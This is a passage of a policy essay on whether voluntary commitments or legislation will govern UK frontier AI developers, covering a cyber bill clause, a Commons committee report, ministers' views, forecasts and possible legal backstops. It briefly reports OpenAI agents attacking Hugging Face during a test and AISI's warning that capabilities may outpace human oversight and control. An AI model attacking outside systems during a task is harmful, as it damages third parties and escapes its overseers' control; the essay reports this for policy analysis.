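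On this reading, the bill would not cover a developer that sells a chatbot only to the public, or a model that nobody outside the company uses yet. It would therefore exclude most of what happens during training and internal testing. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a test, so a similar incident might well fall outside the bill. Google already has duties under the 2018 regulations for its search and cloud businesses, but those concern the security of the services, not the safety of its models.

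Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, an opinion piece for UnHerd, reads the clause much more broadly. She believes it would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their products, require them to run their own tests and punish those that refuse. Her example also depends on an energy company or a data centre using the model, so she and the government disagree less about how the clause would reach AI companies than about how far ministers might then go. Nobody can settle that until ministers publish regulations. Her complaint about procedure is harder to dismiss, because the government added the clause at the last main stage for amendments, which gave Parliament very little time to examine it. Newspapers made a similar complaint about section 40.

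The bill is not yet law. The government introduced it in November 2025 and carried it over into the current session, and the Commons passed it in June 2026. On 30 November the prime minister's office was still promising to pass it and to table another amendment. The security company NCC Group (2026) expects Royal Assent early in 2027. MPs must still agree to the Lords' changes. Ministers must then bring the clause into force and make regulations, and regulators must designate suppliers, before any developer has a duty under it.

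### The ten gaps MPs found

On 13 October the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee questioned former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety, then current representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. The MPs asked the companies how they worked with AISI, according to the committee's announcement, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

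The first report from that inquiry came out on 18 November. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) found that the UK has no legislative framework for frontier AI, that AISI is not a regulator, and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models or disclosure of incidents. It also cannot guarantee that anyone will act if AISI considers a model dangerous and its developer does not. The committee listed ten gaps, several of which match what developers promised at Bletchley and Seoul:

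| What developers promised | What the committee found missing |
|---|---|
| Testing by government before release | A legal power for the government to get access to models |
| Thresholds for intolerable risk | An official definition of which harms and risks are acceptable |
| Openness about how they apply their frameworks | Independent checks on safety claims, and a duty to show evidence of safety before release |
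| Holding back a model that is too dangerous | A power to restrict or stop its deployment |

The other gaps include the lack of compulsory incident reporting, weak protection for whistleblowers, and too few safeguards for open-weight models, which developers cannot recall once they are public. The committee also wants controls on what companies do with a model internally before release, where both the Seoul promises and the cyber bill are weakest.

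Its main proposal is a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm. The report also proposes targeted rules, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. A government that wanted to wait could use the length of this list as a reason. But the committee's members come from three parties and most are Labour MPs, so ministers cannot dismiss the criticism as coming from the opposition. Governments normally respond to such reports within two months, which would be by mid-January 2027.

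### Ministers turn to international rules

Andy Burnham, prime minister since the summer, gave his own answer to MPs on 30 November. He warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails that he wants other countries to accept:

- People can control AI systems, and can tell when one is going wrong and step in.
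- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Burnham hopes to agree these guardrails as a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. The second and third overlap with the gaps the business committee wanted Parliament to fill. Burnham asked the companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with testing. "Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation" (Business Quarter, December 2026) reported that he wanted international principles to come before a British AI bill.

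Six days later, Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected domestic legislation more firmly. He told the BBC that it was "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks go away, according to Corbett (2026), in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*. *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Reynolds thought legally requiring independent tests before release would be counter-productive, because Britain might lose access to the most advanced models. The *Guardian* reported that officials also feared AISI could lose its early access to American systems if a new regulator were created.

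There is a little evidence on the first of these risks. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11% in the European Union. The EU has a general AI law and the UK does not, so the gap fits Reynolds's argument, but it is only four percentage points, and 89% of releases reached the EU without a delay. The UK has no frontier AI law, so the 7% must have other causes. These figures also don't measure the officials' worry about AISI, which could lose its access to models before their public release without any change in what British customers can buy.

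Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Ministers' day-to-day difficulty is that AISI's work depends on the goodwill of the companies that a law would regulate. A threat to legislate is unlikely to frighten those companies if ministers believe that a law would end their cooperation, and on 6 December Reynolds publicly told them he fears it would.

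### A second government's demands

The same developers face pressure from Washington. On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. "Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor" (Reuters, December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by the end of January 2027.

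These commitments are no more binding than the British ones, but they have deadlines, and an outsider can easily check whether a company has hired an auditor. Four of the six companies are the ones that the Commons committee questioned in October. If they meet the December deadline, British ministers will be able to cite the audits as a reason not to legislate. But the American government asked for the audits, and it is not clear that AISI or Parliament will see the results.

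## What does the record predict for frontier AI developers?

Frontier AI developers will probably continue to sign voluntary commitments in Britain and publish the documents they promise. The British cases give much less reason to expect them to keep promises that are expensive or that outsiders cannot check. A UK law written for these companies is also unlikely to be in force before the end of 2028.

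### Seven conditions, applied to AI

The table compares AI with three industries that ministers have previously threatened with legislation. "Better" means the condition makes compliance more likely in AI than it did in the other industry.

| Condition | Press | Advertising | Online platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credible threat | Worse | Worse | Worse |
| Dated trigger | Worse | About the same | Worse |
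| Regulator in waiting | Better | Worse | Better than in 2018, worse than now |
| Conduct outsiders can check | About the same | Worse | Better after a model's release, no better before |
| Few firms | About the same | Better | Better |
| Commercial interest in the rules | Better | Worse | About the same |
| Little power over politicians | About the same | Worse | Worse |

The weakest point is the credibility of the threat to legislate. The bill that ministers postponed in 2025 would have made companies submit their models to AISI for testing, according to City AM's *UK government aligns with US with AI regulation delays*. Peter Kyle also promised to consult on the bill "shortly", but more than a year later no consultation had appeared, according to PoliticsHome's *Labour must deliver its promised AI Bill*. By contrast, newspapers in 1990 faced the threat of a tribunal that an official committee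 had already designed. In the simple bargaining model, a developer that puts the chance of a law at one in ten will offer at most about a third of the legal standard, if meeting a given standard would cost it no more under the law than voluntarily.

No minister has given developers a date for legislation. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) records that when an MP asked in June 2025 when proposals would come, the minister Chris Bryant answered that the government would introduce them as soon as it had some. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Andy Burnham wants G20 countries to agree his Manchester Compact at their November 2027 summit. Developers face no consequence if governments miss that deadline.

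AISI is something like a regulator in waiting for AI. It already tests models, whereas no public body had comparable expertise in newspapers' conduct. But it cannot penalise anyone, unlike Ofcom and Trading Standards, which can penalise broadcasters or advertisers. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues that AISI should never become a regulator, because it would lose its standing as a trusted technical body. If that is right, someone else would have to enforce any rules. In November 2026 the government stressed the role of existing specialist regulators, but they mostly oversee how their own sectors use AI, and none supervises the training of frontier models.

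Outsiders can check some promises easily. Anyone can see whether a company has published a safety framework, and researchers can test a model once it is on sale. Outsiders cannot see how a company uses a model internally, or whether it has ignored one of its own thresholds. Newspaper readers, similarly, could see the stories but not the phone hacking behind some of them. At the Commons Liaison Committee on 30 November, Liam Byrne told Andy Burnham that Anthropic had redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe (Byrne, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). Anthropic may have had good security reasons, but the public cannot judge them. Burnham suggested that independent experts might work inside the labs, which would help more than another published document.

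Few firms develop frontier AI, so a prime minister can speak to most of the leading ones within days. Burnham talked to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind over a single weekend and planned to call OpenAI's next. That resembles the pressure on Google and Microsoft over search results in 2013. But a small group of close rivals can also push each other to lower their standards. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, describes concerns about safety policies that let a company lower its safeguards because a competitor has released a model.

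Developers have some commercial interest in good rules. Businesses will hesitate to buy AI they don't trust, and one company's accident could bring restrictions on all of them, as American nuclear operators realised after Three Mile Island. But as with the press, the people harmed may not be customers. Burnham told MPs that people in the leading labs had said intervention was needed. Social media companies also welcomed regulation in principle before anyone had written the rules, so such statements are weak evidence that developers would accept costly rules.

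Existing law provides a further incentive. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that a taskforce on English private law found that a business could be liable for unintended harm from AI in a range of circumstances.

Newspapers had **power over politicians** because they could attack a minister in print. AI developers can instead offer or withhold investment and early access to models. People also move between government and AI companies. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, took a global lobbying role at Anthropic while intending to stay on as chair of ARIA, a public body that funds research. In her September letter for the House of Commons science committee, Chi Onwurah called this a clear conflict of interest.

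The developers also face opponents that newspapers never had. On 5 December the head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, said independent testing before release should become an established requirement, as it is for aircraft and medicines. A minister who wanted to legislate could cite her.

### Predictions

The percentages below are judgements based on the British cases and on what developers have done since 2023. "The five" are Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft.

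| Prediction | Confidence |
|---|---|
| If Britain offers developers new voluntary commitments by the end of 2027, at least four of the five sign | 85% |
| At least four of the five still have a published safety framework at the end of 2027 | 90% |
| At least one of the five releases a major model before its safety report during 2027 | 75% |
| At least one of the five weakens or drops a published safety promise during 2027 | 80% |
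| AISI gets to test most major American models before release in 2027, without a legal right to do so | 75% |
| By the end of 2028, no Act in force makes frontier developers submit models for testing | 90% |
| By the end of 2028, ministers have used the new clause in the cyber bill to put a duty on at least one frontier developer | 30% |
| If an Act written for frontier developers comes into force by 2032, an incident that seriously harms people in Britain happens first | 70% |

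The first two predictions concern easy, visible acts. In every British case where a threat of legislation won compliance without a law, outsiders could see whether the demand had been met. The third prediction allows for companies publishing what they promised, but too late for it to be useful, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The fourth prediction is more open to dispute. In 2026 developers offered several models, including Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 Cyber, only to selected organisations. No British law required this, and they gave up sales by doing it. This is the best evidence against a pessimistic forecast. But a company that restricts a model can still sell it to large customers and keep its lead over competitors. A company that stops training gives up both, and Anthropic withdrew its promise to stop even if its competitors continued.

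Developers could also keep giving AISI access for reasons unrelated to the threat of British legislation. AISI's tests are useful to them, and they benefit from a good relationship with a respected government tester. Continued access would therefore be weak evidence that the threat is working.

The last prediction needs the most caution, because British laws have not always followed a scandal or disaster. No single disaster led to the soft drinks levy or the supermarket ombudsman. Where a scandal or disaster did occur, the law took effect years later, as it did after the Mirai attack, or never, as with section 40 after phone hacking.

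AI has followed the same course so far. The Lords agreed the cyber bill's clause on AI within four months of the attack on Hugging Face, but no developer yet has a duty under it. A serious incident in Britain would probably speed up a bill but would not guarantee that ministers brought the Act into force. If the 2027 King's Speech includes a frontier AI bill without such an incident, that would be a good reason to raise the forecast for a law.

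### Could developers withhold their models?

Jonathan Reynolds opposes a British law, arguing that most developers are in the United States or China, so Parliament cannot control how they train a model. If Britain made testing compulsory, he says, they might sell elsewhere, and the country would lose tools it needs to defend itself against attackers who have them. In Constantin's account of the interview, Reynolds said that rules with nobody to regulate were as bad as players without rules.

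Byrne's reply, that Parliament can set the terms for AI sold in Britain, is about selling models rather than developing them. A foreign company must obey British law when it sells to British customers, but not in its own laboratory. Britain already regulates food, toys and internet-connected cameras this way. Byrne's committee accepts that most leading developers are outside the UK's jurisdiction, but still recommends placing a legal duty on them.

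The British cases mostly support Byrne for large companies. TikTok and Reddit appealed against their fines, later dropped the appeals, and stayed in the country. The sites that blocked British visitors after Ofcom's action were mostly small pornography businesses with little to lose in Britain. Frontier developers sell subscriptions and cloud services to many British companies, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

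GovAI's researchers measured the withholding of AI models in *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, published in June 2026. They collected 375 releases of large language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. They compared each release in the EU and the UK with its release in the US, then used public sources to judge the most likely reason for any difference.

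| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Releases delayed or withheld | 11% | 7% |
| Meta's releases delayed or withheld | about 26% | about 15% |
| Delay to the highest-ranked model of the day | 71 days, once, for the Claude 3 Opus web app | None |

The percentages come to roughly 41 releases in the EU and 26 in the UK, a total close to the 68 cases whose causes the researchers examined. The researchers tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 cases (82%) mainly to regulation and nine mainly to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support.

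The regulation in question was mostly data protection law, especially its limits on training with personal data. The researchers found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed anything, but the Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect only in August 2025 and were not enforceable during the period studied. Figueiredo (2026), reporting on the study for MLex, says they cautioned that enforcement could create barriers later.

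This supports Byrne's argument more than Reynolds's. Britain already applies a demanding data protection law to these companies and has never had to wait for the best model. Delays became rarer over time, and the researchers found none for publicly released models in the first five months of 2026. Their method may even overstate the role of regulation, since a company explaining a delay publicly would probably rather blame the law than its own product.

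The study is still of some use to Reynolds. The UK and the EU have broadly similar data protection laws, and the study suggests that the EU had more delays because its regulators enforced the law more aggressively and were slower to clarify it. A British testing law with vague requirements could have the same effect. But the study doesn't directly cover compulsory tests, which would take place before a release rather than after it.

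Reynolds's argument is more persuasive about timing. A condition on British sales cannot force a company to show AISI a model before selling it elsewhere. A company could launch in America first and offer the model in Britain only after passing the British test. British customers would wait a few weeks, which is a minor drawback. But AISI, which now sees some models before anyone can buy them, would see this one after its American release, when people who attack British targets may already be using it.

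A narrow duty to allow testing and report incidents would probably not drive any of the large American developers out of Britain, though there is perhaps a 10% chance that one would withdraw its main models over it. AISI would be more likely to lose some of its early access, especially if Washington took the companies' side.

Holding back AI legislation would do little to protect Britain from losing access to frontier models through American export controls. The study records that these controls led Anthropic to pull both Fable, which had been widely available, and Mythos, which it had offered to selected organisations. The study also suggests that US national security concerns may now be a greater barrier for Europe than regulation. eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence* (2026) reports that British lawmakers were already worried in July 2026 about depending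 on models under American control.

### Where the comparison may fail

AI is changing much faster than newspapers or fizzy drinks did. Nearly every law in the British cases took at least five years from the first warning, and a rule written for the AI models of 2024 might have little relevance by 2029. AISI wrote to Burnham on 29 November that AI companies are using AI to build their next models. AISI believes, with great uncertainty, that capabilities could advance "faster than the ability to oversee and control them".

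The speed of AI development makes detailed rules harder to write as well as slower to arrive. The University of Exeter's *EU's AI “guardrails” cannot absorb rapid changes in technology, study warns* describes a study by Harcourt, Radaelli and Trein, who found that the EU tried to anticipate AI's risks with comprehensive rules and then struggled to adapt them. They think American regulators have tools that are easier to tighten when needed, though more by accident than design. This supports both a short Act with adjustable details and voluntary frameworks, which a company can rewrite in a week. Anthropic's change in February 2026 shows that a company can also use that freedom to promise less.

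British self-regulation has usually relied on correcting mistakes afterwards. The ASA can get a misleading advertisement withdrawn, and a newspaper can print an apology, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. A threat of future legislation suits harms that a society can survive, learn from and then prevent. If the first serious harm from AI were irreversible, a law passed in response would come too late to prevent it. This is a reason for the government to act earlier than its predecessors usually have, although the British cases suggest that it won't.

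AISI's technical skill could make voluntary commitments work better than the seven conditions suggest. It recently found that two OpenAI tools had beaten its hardest hacking test in five hours, and few regulators have known an industry's product so directly. The nearest British precedent is from 2013, when the National Crime Agency tested search results and two companies met a specific demand within months. But the agency could publish its findings without asking Google, whereas AISI may be reluctant to criticise companies that could end its access.

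AISI's budget is also limited. In a speech reported by Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), Metreweli contrasted its £80m a year with worldwide AI spending of more than £2tn. The comparison exaggerates the gap, since much of the £2tn goes on chips and data centres, and a testing body does not need to match that spending.

Rules made elsewhere may matter more than any British threat, as they did when a European directive brought in regulation of video on demand. Ministers delayed their AI bill partly because the Trump administration opposed regulation, but American policy could now encourage British regulation instead. In July 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggested that the industry and the administration might soon agree on a regulator modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded body that polices American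 stockbrokers under a federal agency's supervision. That would be co-regulation, much like the British system for broadcast advertising.

In a debate recorded in Hansard's *AI Regulation Bill*, one peer said that an American executive order compelled developers to submit new frontier models for review. If the order works that way in practice, it is harder to argue that a similar British requirement would drive developers away. Strong American rules could also produce good conduct in Britain without any action by British ministers, so good conduct alone would not prove that self-regulation had worked.

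### Four ways to build a backstop

Ministers who wanted a stronger threat could choose from four designs that British governments have tried, separately or together.

| Design | British precedents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve power | Section 40, midata, piracy letters, pornography age checks, emissions reports | Four of five lapsed |
| Commencement on a fixed date | Soft drinks levy; food advertising restrictions | Most drinks changed before the tax began; ministers postponed the advertising rules three times |
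| Regulator named in advance | Press Recognition Panel; supermarket code without an enforcer | The Panel existed but section 40 stayed unused; suppliers waited years for an adjudicator |
| Review with a published test | Women on boards, sugar in food, the press in 1990 | One target met, one missed without consequence, one failed review that ministers did not act on |

Ministers are now pursuing a reserve power through the cyber bill. Such a power is quick to pass and leaves room to adapt as the technology changes. Smith objects that it would give politicians too much discretion, while the history of section 40 raises the opposite worry, that ministers will never use it. Ministers did use the emissions power, because Parliament required them to act by a set date or explain why they had not. A similar requirement in the cyber bill would place little burden on the government.

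A fixed date for legal duties works if companies believe it. The EU tried this with AI by introducing a voluntary code of practice before legal duties for general-purpose models. Slaughter and May's *AI Act deadline missed as EU GPAI Code delayed until August* reported that the code missed its May 2025 deadline, leaving little time before the duties were due on 2 August, but they still took effect on time. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code, and Meta refused. The date should be in the Act itself, because ministers postponed Britain's food advertising rules when they could easily move the date. However, a date fixed years ahead may arrive before the technical standards are ready.

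Naming a regulator early shortens the wait after an incident because the staff and procedures already exist, though ministers can still choose not to use them. For AI, the choice between AISI and Ofcom is awkward because AISI has the knowledge but depends on cooperation, while Ofcom has enforcement experience but would need to recruit people who understand frontier models. Giving enforcement to Ofcom and leaving the tests to AISI would answer part of the Tony Blair Institute's objection, but companies might still be wary of AISI if its findings could lead to a fine.

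With a published test, developers would know exactly what they must do to avoid a law. Ritchie's *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* proposes turning the voluntary principles from Seoul into requirements, and the same principles could serve as the test. It might require every major developer to give AISI access before release, report serious incidents within a set time and let an independent reviewer check its framework. In 1993 David Calcutt judged the press system a failure and ministers still declined to act, so failing the test needs an automatic consequence. For example, an Act could bring the duties into force on a stated date unless an independent reviewer found that developers had passed and the Commons voted for a delay.

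This last design is close to the conditional, time-limited statute that Halfteck recommended in place of informal threats. Developers might meet the test but neglect whatever it left out, as drinks companies did by cutting sugar to just below the tax threshold. The design also requires a bill, which the government has so far declined to introduce.
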